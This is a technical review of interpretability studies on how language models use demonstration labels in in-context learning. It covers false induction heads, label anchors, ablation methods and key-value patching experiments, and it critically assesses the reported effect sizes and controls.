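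Random labels make the problem worse because they produce smaller starting gaps. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, removing the chosen heads reduced the random-label gap by 116%. (A figure over 100% means that accuracy ended up higher with random labels than with correct ones.) Removing the random heads reduced it by 47%, which is impressive only if the gap was large. Accuracies from 1,000 prompts come in steps of 0.1 points, so the starting gap could have been as small as 1.9 points and still yielded both percentages. If so, removing the chosen heads reduced the gap by 2.2 points, and removing the random heads reduced it by 0.9.

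Sampling error alone could produce differences of this size. An accuracy near 50%, measured on 1,000 prompts, has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Even a starting gap of twice 1.9 points would be within two standard errors of zero. The RTE results are just as unstable. With random labels, removing the chosen heads narrowed the RTE gap by 142%, while removing the random heads nearly quadrupled it. Leaving out MRPC and RTE lowers the average reduction from 31.5% to about 15% for random labels, but only from 38% to about 32% for permuted labels, so the permuted-label result depends much less on small gaps.

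### Better answers or a smaller gap

The gap between accuracy under correct labels and accuracy under false labels can narrow because accuracy under false labels rises or because accuracy under correct labels falls. Only a rise under false labels means that removing the heads restored correct answers.

On Financial Phrasebank, removing the five heads raised accuracy by about 15 points with permuted labels and by 2.3 points with correct labels. On MRPC, accuracy with correct labels fell by 5.7 points, from 57.9% to 52.2%, while accuracy with permuted labels went from 49.7% to 49.1%. The gap between the two shrank by 62%, although the model answered no better with permuted labels. The gap also narrowed on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, but 5.9 of the 6.1 points came from lower accuracy with correct labels.

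Averaged over all fourteen datasets, removing the five heads raises accuracy under permuted labels by about 8 points, from 37.4% to roughly 45%, and lowers accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. The gap between the two narrows by a little over 9 points. Accuracy under permuted labels is still about 20 points below what the full model achieves with correct demonstrations.

The average loss with correct demonstrations is small, but some datasets lose more. Halawi and colleagues report this loss three times, once alongside each kind of false label. It is 5.9, 7.8 and 8.4 points on TREC, and 3.6, 9.4 and 6.2 on SICK. The correct demonstrations are the same in every comparison, so the three figures for a dataset should differ only by chance, and their spread gives some idea of how noisy the results for single datasets are. TREC's loss is too consistent to be chance. The heads seem to help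 on that task when the labels are true, as one would expect of heads that copy labels whether or not they are true. Most other tasks lose little because the ordinary meaning of the label words already points to the right answer.

SST-2 needs separate treatment because it has the largest gap in the table and contributes the most points to the average. With correct labels, its accuracy rose by 5.9 points without the chosen heads, but it also rose by 5.5 without the random heads, 6.1 without the late heads and 6.5 without the late MLPs. Such different removals are unlikely to all help by about the same amount. More likely, the full model's figure comes from a different mix of prompts, since SST-2 was the only dataset for which Halawi and colleagues used fifteen prompt formats. Comparing the chosen heads with the random heads avoids this problem, and the effect is still large, with a gap of 24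 points without the chosen heads and 57 without the random ones.

### Why the other false labels show less

The weaker results for half-correct and random labels fit the idea that these heads copy. When half the labels in a prompt are correct, or when the labels in a two-class task are random, copying favours neither answer, so removing a copying head should make little difference. Removing it also cannot restore the help that correct labels would have given.

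The results for individual datasets support this, as they show no consistent direction. With half-correct labels, the gap narrowed by 66% on Poem Sentiment and 47% on AG News, but it widened by 20% on SICK and 29% on TREC. Sampling error probably explains some of this variation, because these gaps are smaller than the ones for permuted labels.

A head that responded specifically to false labels would still push the model toward wrong answers in a half-correct prompt, so removing it should help on most tasks. The uneven results give little support to the idea that these heads work this way, but an average reduction of 15% doesn't rule out that some of them respond somewhat more strongly to false labels.

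### Heads chosen on one task and tested on others

Halawi and colleagues chose the five heads by their attention on the toy task Unnatural, then tested them on tasks that had played no part in the choice. There are about 147 billion ways to pick five heads out of 448. If a researcher tried many sets on the test datasets and reported the one that narrowed the gap most, part of its apparent effect would be luck. Halawi and colleagues avoided this common error because attention scores on Unnatural contain no information about accuracy on film reviews or business news.

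Transfer also narrows down what the heads could be doing. A head that only raised the probability of "sport" after certain words in Unnatural would not matter in a prompt about financial news. A head that matters in both tasks has to respond to something they share, such as the relation between a query, earlier inputs of the same class, and their labels.

The transfer is uneven, however, and similarity to the toy task doesn't predict where it works best. The toy task, Unnatural, is a kind of topic classification, but removing the five heads shrank the gap by only 22% on DBpedia, which sorts descriptions into fourteen topics, compared with 33% on Financial Phrasebank. On DBpedia, the late heads as a group account for about 24 points of the gap and the chosen five for about 8, so other late heads must cause much of the effect there. A search on DBpedia itself might have found five different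 heads.

Attention may also be the wrong measure for ranking heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* compares ways of finding the heads that models use to retrieve information from a long text when the question doesn't repeat the text's wording. One method ranks heads by what their output contributes to the answer, and others rank them by attention. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads by contribution lowered the score for overlap with the reference answer from 0.401 to zero, while removing the top 50 by the best attention-based ranking lowered it only to 0.292. The model could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic without the top 50 heads by contribution, so it had not simply broken down.

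Copying labels is a different task, and the comparison involves 50 heads instead of five. But the prefix-matching score is also an attention score, and Halawi and colleagues chose the heads before looking at what they write. Ranking heads by contribution might identify five in GPT-J whose removal restores more accuracy.

### What happens with more heads

Removing more than five heads would change little if those five did nearly all the copying, but would keep narrowing the gap if many heads shared it. Halawi and colleagues tried removing 5, 15, 35 and 75 heads, the largest set being about a sixth of the model's heads. They published the results as a graph, without the numerical values. They ran this test only on Unnatural, the task they had used to rank the heads, so it can't show how many heads matter on the other fourteen datasets.

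On those datasets, removing all 192 late heads reduces the average gap to 16.9 points, only about 2 points less than the 19 or so that remain after removing just the chosen five. At first sight, those five account for nearly all of the late heads' combined effect on the gap.

The table above shows that this near-equality is partly a result of averaging. On AG News, removing all late heads cuts the gap from 23.5 points to 4.1, while removing the chosen five leaves 15.9. On SST-2, by contrast, removing all late heads leaves a gap 10 points larger than removing the five does. Some of the other late heads may counteract the false label on film reviews, so removing them along with the copying heads cancels part of the benefit. Or removing 192 heads may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to copying.

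A study of simpler copying gives an idea of how the effect can depend on the number of heads. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. They then measured the probability of the word that had come right after it in the list. They worked with four families of models that have between seven and nine billion parameters, ranked the heads by an ordinary induction score, and removed between 1 and 300. Here are some of their results for the base version of Gemma 2:

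| Heads removed | Probability without top induction heads | Probability without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Removing the top five heads eliminates only about a sixth of the probability. Most of it disappears between the removal of the twentieth head and the thirtieth, so a test that stopped at 20 would have badly underestimated the heads' combined effect. Results differ in other models. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, removing ten heads was enough to cut the probability by about two-thirds. When Bajaj and colleagues removed induction heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers, the probability fell less than when they removed the same number from the whole model. They conclude that the heads responsible are spread throughout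 the model's layers.

The right-hand column shows that removing many heads can do damage whichever heads they are. Gemma 2 loses nearly as much without 100 random heads as without 100 induction heads. This doesn't happen in every model (in the instruction-tuned Mistral, removing 100 random heads raised the probability), but it recurs in a second experiment. Bajaj and colleagues showed models ten lists of letters, each followed by its copy except the last, which the model had to copy itself. They scored how reliably the model continued from one letter to the next. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 0.98 intact, 0.28 without 50 induction heads and 0.90 without 50 random heads. It scored 0.12 without 100 induction heads and 0.21 without 100 random heads. Removing 100 heads of either kind ruined the task, so the comparison at that size reveals little about induction heads.

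Removing five heads is less likely to cause this kind of general damage, and GPT-J's results with five random heads support that. The control is a single random set, though, and Halawi and colleagues don't report results for others. A stricter control would remove heads that attend to labels regardless of class. If that left the gap unchanged, the effect would depend on matching by class and not just on attention to labels.

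### Setting a head to zero or to its average

Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that removing a head entirely can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, because the head's output need not be centred on zero.

Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, can remove more than the label information the head copies. For example, a head might add 4 units along some direction of the residual stream when it copies "Positive" and 2 units when it copies "Negative". The average is 3, and only the difference of one unit above or below it depends on the label. Zero ablation also removes the constant 3, on which later layers may rely. Mean ablation replaces both values with 3, so later layers receive an input that is close to what they usually receive but no longer depends on which label the head attended to.

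*Overthinking the Truth* suggests that zeroing the heads may have lowered accuracy in general, hiding part of the benefit, and that this could be why the accuracy gap didn't close completely. If so, 38.9% is an underestimate. But it could also be an overestimate, if some of the change comes from losing the constant part of each head's output rather than from losing the copying. The paper suggests that future work replace each head's output with its average instead.

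Calibrated accuracy partly guards against this problem. If the constant part of a head's output favours one label on every query, removing it shifts all the probabilities in the same direction, and the calibrated threshold shifts with them, provided it is recomputed for the altered model. Calibration doesn't guard against more complex effects, such as a later MLP responding to the missing constant differently on each input.

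Bajaj and colleagues compared two methods in their word-list experiment. The first blocked a head's attention, which amounts to zero ablation. The second set all of the head's attention scores to their mean, so that it attended equally to every position. Both reduced the probability of the next word in the list, but the second reduced it less. Because the effect appears under both methods, it can't come only from forcing the head's output to zero.

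Their second method, however, differs from the one Halawi and colleagues propose. A head with uniform attention still copies from the current prompt. In a film-review prompt, it would write a blend of everything it attends to, including both labels, so its output would change if the labels changed. Replacing a head's output with its average gives the same result for every prompt. Uniform attention would still be a useful test for false induction heads, because it removes the matching by class but leaves the copying intact.

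In at least one case, the choice of method reversed the finding. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* describes a small study of one layer in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream into recurring patterns, and found one pattern that became active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. Setting one head to zero reduced that activity by 57%, which looked like proof that the head drives the pattern, but setting the same head to its average output raised the activity by 7%.

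When the author removed a different head, another pattern in the same layer fell by about 30% under both methods, so the methods don't always disagree. The study does show that a large effect under zero ablation may vanish under mean ablation, even for heads involved in repetition. But it is a spare-time project, its effect sizes come from a single run, and it measures an internal pattern instead of the model's answers, so it can't show that the five-head result is wrong.

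The random heads in GPT-J only partly address this concern. They show that setting five heads to zero doesn't narrow the gap by itself. But if the chosen heads have much larger constant outputs than the random ones, zeroing the chosen heads disturbs the model more. Mean ablation of the same five heads would resolve the concern, and it would require little beyond the original experiment except a set of prompts to average over.

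### A result from one model

All the five-head results come from GPT-J, although Halawi and colleagues also scored the heads of GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX. GPT-J has the widest accuracy gap of the three and depends most on its late heads, so the test was most likely to succeed there. In later work, removing related heads from other models hasn't always had the expected effect.

There is no known repeat of the five-head test on a model released since 2024, though one may exist. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, study a related problem in which models must infer a rule from demonstrations, one of which follows a corrupted rule. They find that this single demonstration substantially lowers performance. Misleading demonstrations are therefore still a problem, but in these tasks the model needs the demonstrations to infer the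 rule, whereas it can often label a film review correctly without any.

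## Label tokens as anchors for what the demonstrations say

A head can match by class only if each label token already holds the class of the input before it. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used prompts with only correct labels to study how label tokens acquire such information and how the model later uses it.

"Label Words are Anchors" hypothesizes that label tokens gather the content of the demonstrations in early layers, and that the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, reads that content from the label tokens in later layers. The paper calls the label tokens anchors because information collects there before the model uses it.

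### Measuring the flow into and out of labels

An attention weight can be large and still have little effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the rate at which the model's loss changes with it. For layer ℓ, the saliency of the connection from position *j* to position *i* is

I_ℓ(*i*, *j*) = | Σ_h A_h,ℓ(*i*, *j*) · ∂L/∂A_h,ℓ(*i*, *j*) |.

A_h,ℓ(*i*, *j*) is the attention that head *h* gives from position *i* to position *j*, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if that attention dropped to zero. If a head gives a label token 0.2 of its attention and the derivative is −3, the product is −0.6, so removing that attention would raise the loss by about 0.6. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with attention, which is only roughly true.

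The formula sums over heads before taking the absolute value, so a head that lowers the loss can cancel one that raises it. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they took the absolute value for each head first, so cancellation probably doesn't distort the overall pattern. Either way, the formula gives one number per connection and layer, and doesn't show which heads produce it.

From these numbers they computed three averages for each layer. With p_1 to p_C for the label tokens and *q* for the final position, the averages are

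S_wp = mean of I_ℓ(p_k, *j*) over all label tokens p_k and all earlier positions *j*,

S_pq = mean of I_ℓ(*q*, p_k) over all label tokens p_k,

S_ww = mean of I_ℓ(*i*, *j*) over all other pairs with *j* < *i*.

S_wp measures the flow from the text into the labels, S_pq measures the flow from the labels to the final position, and S_ww measures all other flows as a baseline. "Text" here means everything before a label, so the flow into the second label includes flow from the first demonstration.

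Wang and colleagues computed the averages in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on SST-2, AG News, TREC and EmoC, a dataset of dialogues classified by emotion. They used 1,000 test inputs per dataset, with one demonstration per class in each prompt, and averaged the results over five random seeds. In the early layers, S_wp is high and S_pq is low. S_wp shrinks with depth, and in the deep layers, roughly the second half of the model, S_pq is the largest of the three. S_wp and S_pq both usually exceed S_ww. Prompts with two demonstrations per class gave similar results.

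These averages cover very different numbers of connections. An SST-2 prompt in this experiment has about 37 tokens, which gives 666 connections between positions. Only two run from a label to the final position, and about 25 run from earlier text to a label. For the two label-to-final connections to match the combined saliency of the roughly 640 remaining ones, S_pq would have to be about 320 times S_ww. A high S_pq means that a typical label-to-final connection matters more than a typical connection elsewhere, but the other connections may still have more saliency in total.

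### Cutting the labels off from the text

To test the first hypothesis, Wang and colleagues set all attention from label tokens to earlier positions to zero, either in the first five layers or in the last five. In those layers, a label token keeps its own information but receives none from the text before it. They ran the test in GPT2-XL and GPT-J and measured label loyalty, which is how often the modified model chooses the same label as the intact one, and word loyalty, which is the overlap between the five most probable next words in each.

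Blocking label tokens in the first five layers changed the outputs considerably. Blocking them in the last five layers, or blocking randomly chosen non-label tokens, had hardly any effect. Extending the block to more late layers made no difference.

The random tokens are a more informative control than the late layers. A change at a label token can reach the final position only through attention in a later layer, so a change in the last layer can't affect the answer, and a change in the few layers before it has little opportunity to. Blocking in late layers would therefore have had little effect even if label tokens kept gathering content throughout the model. The comparison with random tokens supports the hypothesis because early blocking at label tokens affects the answer, while early blocking at random tokens hardly does.

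In one AG News example, GPT2-XL still ranked "World" above the other three labels with the early layers blocked. But its five most probable next words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". In this prompt, the block stopped the model from predicting a topic word next but left its top-ranked label unchanged. Label tokens may therefore pick up some information about the format of the task in the early layers, and a head could not use that information to match a beet with onions.

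### Predicting the answer from attention

To test the second hypothesis, Wang and colleagues measured how well attention to the label tokens predicts the model's output. In each layer, they added up all heads' attention from the final position to each label, used these totals as label scores, and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For "Positive", the AUC is the probability that this label gets more attention in a randomly chosen prompt that the model answers "Positive" than in one it answers "Negative". An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect prediction.

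Averaged over the four datasets, the AUC approaches 0.8 in the deep layers of both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Wang and colleagues also calculated how much of the total excess over 0.5 had built up by each layer:

R_ℓ = Σ_{i ≤ ℓ} (AUC_i − 0.5) / Σ_{i ≤ N} (AUC_i − 0.5),

where N is the number of layers. R_ℓ stays close to zero in the early layers and rises through the middle and later ones.

The AUC compares attention with the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. This is useful because GPT2-XL was not good at these tasks. With one demonstration per class, its accuracy averaged 51.9%. On EmoC, which has four classes, it was 15.4%, below the 25% expected from uniform guessing.

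But the AUC is a correlation, and with correct labels two explanations fit it equally well. The model may attend to "Positive" because the query resembles the favourable review before that label, and so answer "Positive". Or it may already favour "Positive" from reading the query, and attend to the matching token. A further experiment makes the second explanation less likely. Wang and colleagues replaced the SST-2 labels with "A" and "B", so that only the demonstrations could link a letter to a sentiment. GPT2-XL and GPT-J did little better than chance on these prompts, so they used LLaMA-33B, which reached 83.0% with eight demonstrations per class. Blocking in the early layers again had the largest effect, and attention in the deeper layers again predicted the answer.

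### Changing what the model reads

If attention to the labels determines the answer, adjusting it should change accuracy. Wang and colleagues multiplied the attention from the final position to each label token by a factor exp(β), with a separate β for every label, head and layer, and trained the factors on four additional examples per class. GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%. Putting the additional examples into the prompt as demonstrations instead lowered accuracy to 46.9%.

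Most of the gain came from SST-2 (29 points) and EmoC (26 points), while TREC gained only 3. Each factor raises or lowers attention to a label in the same proportion for every query, much like the intercept in a logistic regression, so it can correct a bias toward one label. Calibration also does this, but the experiment's baseline was uncalibrated prompts. The results are good evidence that attention to label tokens steers the answer, but weaker evidence that the adjusted model makes better use of the demonstrations' content.

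In a second application, Wang and colleagues compressed the demonstrations by keeping only the hidden states of the label tokens and of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". This made the models 1.8 times faster on average. GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, but GPT2-XL's fell from 51.9% to 45.0%.

GPT-J's predicted label matched its full-prompt prediction 89% of the time. When randomly chosen words replaced the label tokens, agreement dropped to 49%, though the best of 20 random sets reached 71% agreement and 52.3% accuracy. Label tokens are the best positions to keep, but other positions also hold usable information. The label states were also not enough by themselves, because without the formatting words, the models gave common words such as "the" a higher probability than any label.

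The anchors may also explain some errors that aren't caused by false labels. On TREC, Wang and colleagues compared the label tokens' key vectors, which determine how much attention each token attracts. The two labels with the most similar keys, "Description" and "Entity", were the pair that GPT2-XL confused most.

### Anchors and false induction heads side by side

Wang et al. and Halawi et al. both studied GPT-J, and both concluded that the decisive reading of label tokens happens in the later part of the model. Their experiments differ in almost every other respect.

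| | Label anchors | False induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the prompt | Correct | Correct, permuted, half correct or random |
| Demonstrations | Mostly one per class | Up to 40 |
| Unit of analysis | All heads in a layer, added together | Single heads |
| What they compare attention with | The label the model outputs | The class of the query |
| What they remove | Attention from label tokens to earlier text | The output of five heads |

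The two sets of experiments complement each other. The copying explanation assumes that label tokens depend on the earlier text, and blocking them shows that they do. Halawi and colleagues examined what individual heads write to the residual stream and found that it favours the labels those heads attend to. The AUC can't show this because it is based on attention alone.

Summing attention across heads also doesn't show how many of them attend more to the matching label. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer. Suppose one of them gives the matching label 0.6 of its attention and the other label 0.1, while the remaining 15 give 0.05 to each. The layer's totals are then 1.35 and 0.85, a difference of 0.5 that comes entirely from one head. The difference would be about the same if all 16 heads favoured the matching label by about 0.03 each. An AUC of 0.8 could therefore come from a few specialised heads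 or from a slight tendency in all of them.

A layer's total may also combine attention from heads with different functions. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes task-recognition heads, which attend to the demonstrations' labels and help establish which answers are possible, from task-learning heads, which attend mainly to the query and help choose the right answer. On seven datasets, the top 3% of task-recognition heads and the top induction heads both overlapped more from one dataset to another than the top 3% of task-learning heads did. Some of the attention that Wang and colleagues measured may therefore come from heads that establish the possible labels and do little to match the query to a class.

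The simplest way to combine the two accounts is to assume that the same heads read the anchors whether the labels are true or false. No direct test of this in GPT-J is known. A researcher could score all 448 heads on the same prompts with correct and permuted labels and check whether the same heads score highest in both cases.

The closest experiment, by Gao and Gao, used newer models. The labels were topic words such as "animal" and "food", correct in one version of each prompt and swapped in the other. Gao and Gao studied the same set of heads in both versions and found that, averaged over the two, those heads carry much of the demonstrations' influence on the answer. This supports a shared mechanism, although they chose their heads by a different method and did not examine the five heads in GPT-J.

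### A correct answer that later layers override

Liu (2026) objects in *In-Context Fixation* that the anchor account covers only part of what happens when labels mislead. The account predicts that the model will promote the labels it reads, but not that the model will hold the correct answer in its middle layers and lose it later.

In Liu's experiments, eight demonstrations all had the same label, such as "cat", and the query described a dog. Liu used the logit lens to decode predictions from each of the 16 layers of a small Llama model. At layers 9 to 11 the decoded answer was correct almost every time, and by layer 14 it was always wrong. With balanced labels, the middle layers were equally accurate, and final accuracy was 49%.

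A later reversal doesn't require a separate overriding mechanism, however. The residual stream is a sum, so later heads can reverse the answer by promoting the demonstrated label strongly enough to outweigh what earlier layers added. Suppose the middle layers have added 3 units in favour of "dog" over "cat", and later heads then read the label tokens and add 5 units in favour of "cat". The decoded answer changes from "dog" to "cat", although no component has removed or corrected anything.

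GPT-J's behaviour with permuted labels fits this explanation, since removing only its late attention heads restores as much accuracy as removing its entire late layers. If the late MLPs did much of the overriding on their own, removing only the heads should have restored less.

Liu's evidence for a correct intermediate answer comes from accuracy figures that cover only queries about dogs, so a middle layer that decoded to "dog" for every query would also score 100%. Liu reversed the labels and found the same collapse in the final answers, but ruling out this bias would require decoding the middle layers on those reversed prompts. Accuracy also fell by half in the upper layers when the labels were balanced, so some of the decline isn't due to misleading labels.

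Jiao and colleagues found a similar sequence in their rule-inference tasks. When the prompt contains one corrupted demonstration, the intermediate layers encode both the correct rule and the corrupted one, and the model becomes confident of an answer only in the late layers. The late layers seem to select between two candidates here, which is a weaker claim than saying they overwrite a finished answer.

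The objection identifies a gap. The two hypotheses explain how the answer comes to depend on the labels, but they include no other source for a correct intermediate answer.

### The colon before the label

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) divide the model's work on a prompt into three steps. The model first encodes each input text, including the query, at the token (usually a colon) just before its label. It then merges each demonstration's encoding into the label token that follows. Finally, at the colon after the query, it retrieves the label tokens whose merged content resembles the query and copies their labels. They tested this account in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on six classification datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt.

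The first step corrects the anchor account. To find where a text's content collects, Cho and colleagues compared the model's hidden states with representations from a separate sentence-encoding model, checking whether the same texts were neighbours in both. In the 80-layer version of Llama 3, the states at the colon matched best, while those at the label tokens matched poorly. The match at the colon developed over roughly the first 28 layers. The content therefore collects at the colon before it reaches the label token. This also changes how to read Wang and colleagues' compression experiment, because the formatting words they had to keep included the colons.

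The query's colon also holds such an encoding, which comes mostly from the query's own text. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier that assigns each hidden state to the class with the nearest average. At layer 34, it was right 84.3% of the time, while the complete model's answers were right 66.2% of the time. An intermediate layer can therefore contain a better answer than the one the model gives, even when no label is false. But the model's own output step, applied at layer 34, reached only 49.3%, so at that depth the information is mostly not yet in the form of a label word. In Liu's much smaller model, the middle layers apparently did hold it in that form.

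### False labels at the merging step

Cho and colleagues tested whether merging depends on the label being correct. They counted the heads that attend strongly from a label token to the colon before it, first with correct labels and then with wrong ones, and found almost identical counts. These heads carry the text's content to the label whether or not the label matches the text.

The state at the label token does differ, though. A classifier trained on the colon states could still detect the text's class there whether the label was correct or wrong, but it did better when the label was correct. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the two signals adding together. The directions that represent a text's class and a label's meaning partly overlap, so a correct label strengthens the class signal and a wrong one weakens it. For example, if a favourable review contributes 1 unit along the shared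 direction and the label contributes 0.3 for "Positive" or −0.3 for "Negative", the totals are 1.3 and 0.7.

This bears on Halawi and colleagues' suggestion that late heads attend to a feature encoding whether a demonstration is correct. True and false demonstrations leave different traces even though no component has compared the label with the text. A head that matches on class would match a wrongly labelled demonstration less strongly and should attend to it slightly less, which is the opposite of what a head that attends more to false labels would do. In a prompt with half its labels correct, the class-matching head would attend more to the true ones.

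Cho and colleagues suggest that the overlap is smaller in larger models, whose hidden states have more dimensions, and that this makes them more sensitive to wrong labels. They infer this from earlier findings on model size and did not test it.

### How much passes through the labels

At the retrieval step, Cho and colleagues found many heads that attend from the query's colon to the labels, but more than half of these did not attend enough to labels of the right class. Averaged over all heads, attention to those labels was barely higher than to other labels, while in the best heads it was clearly higher. This fits a few selective heads better than a slight tendency in all of them. The selective heads overlapped considerably but not completely between datasets, which is consistent with the mixed results of choosing five heads on one task and removing them on fourteen others.

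To measure how much each step matters, Cho and colleagues cut the corresponding attention connections in Llama 3 8B, which had an accuracy of 68.6% when intact. The table shows how accuracy changed when they cut a connection in every layer, and how it changed when they cut the same number of random connections.

| Connection cut | Change in points | Random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
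| Query text to its colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the query's colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| For comparison: no demonstrations at all | −17.9 | |

The demonstrations add 17.9 points to accuracy. Cutting the connection from the label tokens to the query's colon removes 10.2 of those points, so about 43% of the gain does not depend on that connection.

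One such route runs from earlier colons to later ones. At each demonstration's colon, the model predicts a label for that input before seeing the one in the prompt, and it can copy this prediction to later colons. Cutting the links between colons lowers performance by 1.6 points. If the labels in the prompt were false, this route would carry the model's predictions for earlier inputs, and at least some of those predictions would be correct.

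Cutting the connection from colon to label has a surprisingly small effect, given that this step is supposed to supply the label tokens with their content. One possible reason is that label tokens can also collect content directly from the words of the text. Wang and colleagues found a large effect when they blocked all earlier positions. Another possible reason is that these demonstrations had correct labels with ordinary meanings, so the model may have been able to recognise a favourable review without information about which text came before "Positive".

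Copying from label tokens also can't explain every correct answer. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a model that could only copy would always fail when none of the demonstrations has the correct label. Accuracy drops sharply on such prompts, but models still get some answers right.

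## How a label token is written, matched and copied

Blocking attention to and from label tokens shows that a model uses them, but not what information they store or how a head selects one label over another. Gao and Gao traced how a label token is written, matched and copied in three open models without instruction tuning (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). They extend the three-step outline in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* by identifying which heads carry out the steps and in what form the label token stores the information.

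Their prompts look like this:

```
An otter slept on the riverbank -> foo
The stew needs more salt -> bar
A heron stood in the reeds -> foo
We baked the bread before dawn -> bar
Two foxes crossed the road ->
```

The labels are arbitrary, so the model can learn only from the prompt that "foo" goes with animals and "bar" with food. No label is true or false in the ordinary sense, so experimenters can study copying without interference from the label words' meanings. Nearly all the experiments use two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations. The work is a single preprint, and no one appears to have independently replicated it yet.

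Gao and Gao score each prompt by its margin, the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's, measured in nats (natural-log units). At a margin of 0.7 nats, the correct label is about twice as probable as the wrong one, and at 2 nats, about seven times as probable. Margins vary a good deal between their sets of prompts, so an effect of 1 nat can be most of the margin in one experiment and a small part of it in another.

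### What a label token holds

A position's key helps determine how much attention a head gives it, and its value is what the head copies. Gao and Gao found that a label token's key depends on the class of the sentence before it, while its value depends on the label itself. The first "foo" in the example therefore has a key for "animal" and a value for "foo".

Gao and Gao separated the two by changing the prompt in different ways. One change swaps "foo" and "bar" throughout and leaves the sentences alone, so the correct answer for the foxes becomes "bar". The other keeps every label but replaces one sentence with a sentence of the other class. For instance, if a sentence about soup replaces the one about the heron, "foo" follows one sentence about an animal and one about a dish. They then patched either the label tokens' keys or their values from the changed prompt into the original run.

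The table gives the results for Qwen in nats. The last two columns are for patches limited to the eight heads that most sharply favour matching labels.

| Change to the prompt | Change in margin | Patching the keys of eight heads | Patching the values of eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
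| One sentence replaced by another of the same class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

Exchanging the labels has its effect mostly through the attention heads' values. Patching the values of all heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduces 86% of the change. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in these layers account for about half of the effect.

Changing a sentence's class affects the answer through the keys, and patching the keys in the same layers reproduces 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. The paper's text attributes this figure to the keys alone, but its list of results attributes it to the keys and values together. The figures for the eight heads don't have this ambiguity, and they support the same conclusion. Substituting a new sentence of the same class and length has almost no effect. The label token may well hold other facts about its sentence,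 but in these prompts only the class affects the answer.

Patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer exactly reproduces the effect of exchanging the labels, but this is not evidence about what the model has learned, because it would happen even in an untrained transformer. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so once the keys and values there match those of the changed prompt, every other position must compute the same thing as it does in that prompt. Gao and Gao point this out and rely instead on patches limited to certain layers, or to keys or values alone.

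They report the same division between keys and values in SmolLM3 and Llama. However, their figures for those models come from patching keys and values together, and changing a sentence has a much smaller effect there, 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama. The evidence for separate keys and values is therefore strongest in Qwen. In Llama, the class matters mainly in the middle layers. Patching the label tokens in layers 7 to 13 or 14 to 20 moves the margin by 0.15 nats, while patching the first or last seven layers moves it by at most 0.04.

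### How the class reaches the label

The word "foo" contains no information about otters, so attention has to bring the class to it. In Qwen, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23, which Gao and Gao call writer heads, attend from a label token back to its own sentence and add the class to the label's residual stream. The evidence for these heads is stronger as a group than individually. The top twenty together carry between 64% and 92% of the effect of changing a sentence, but none carries more than 5%, and removing six of them does no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

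For each task, they add information along a single direction in the residual stream, and this direction is the same whichever label follows the sentence. One end of the direction represents "animal" and the other "food", so one direction is enough for two classes.

In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added this direction to the label tokens on tasks that the model doesn't learn by itself. Adding it all at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the amount, the gain fell to 0.20 for the single layer and rose to 0.69 for the four layers. They take this as a sign that each layer reads and reshapes what the previous one wrote. A simpler possible explanation is that a large addition at one layer takes the residual stream outside its usual range.

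Some classes, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, never become usable keys, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. The model doesn't represent these classes in a simple form at any layer, so the writer heads have no class information to pass on. When Gao and Gao wrote a matching signal into both the query and the labels of its class, accuracy on prompts with such classes rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it in only one of the two places had almost no effect. Because the researchers chose which labels matched the query, the experiment shows that later heads can use a match, but not that they could have found it.

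A label token may also hold more than the class of its own sentence. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, the representations of later demonstrations also include information from earlier ones, especially the one just before. Some tasks need this transfer between demonstrations, while others work largely without it. Where it occurs, a false label early in the prompt could change how the model represents later demonstrations, as well as what a head copies from that label.

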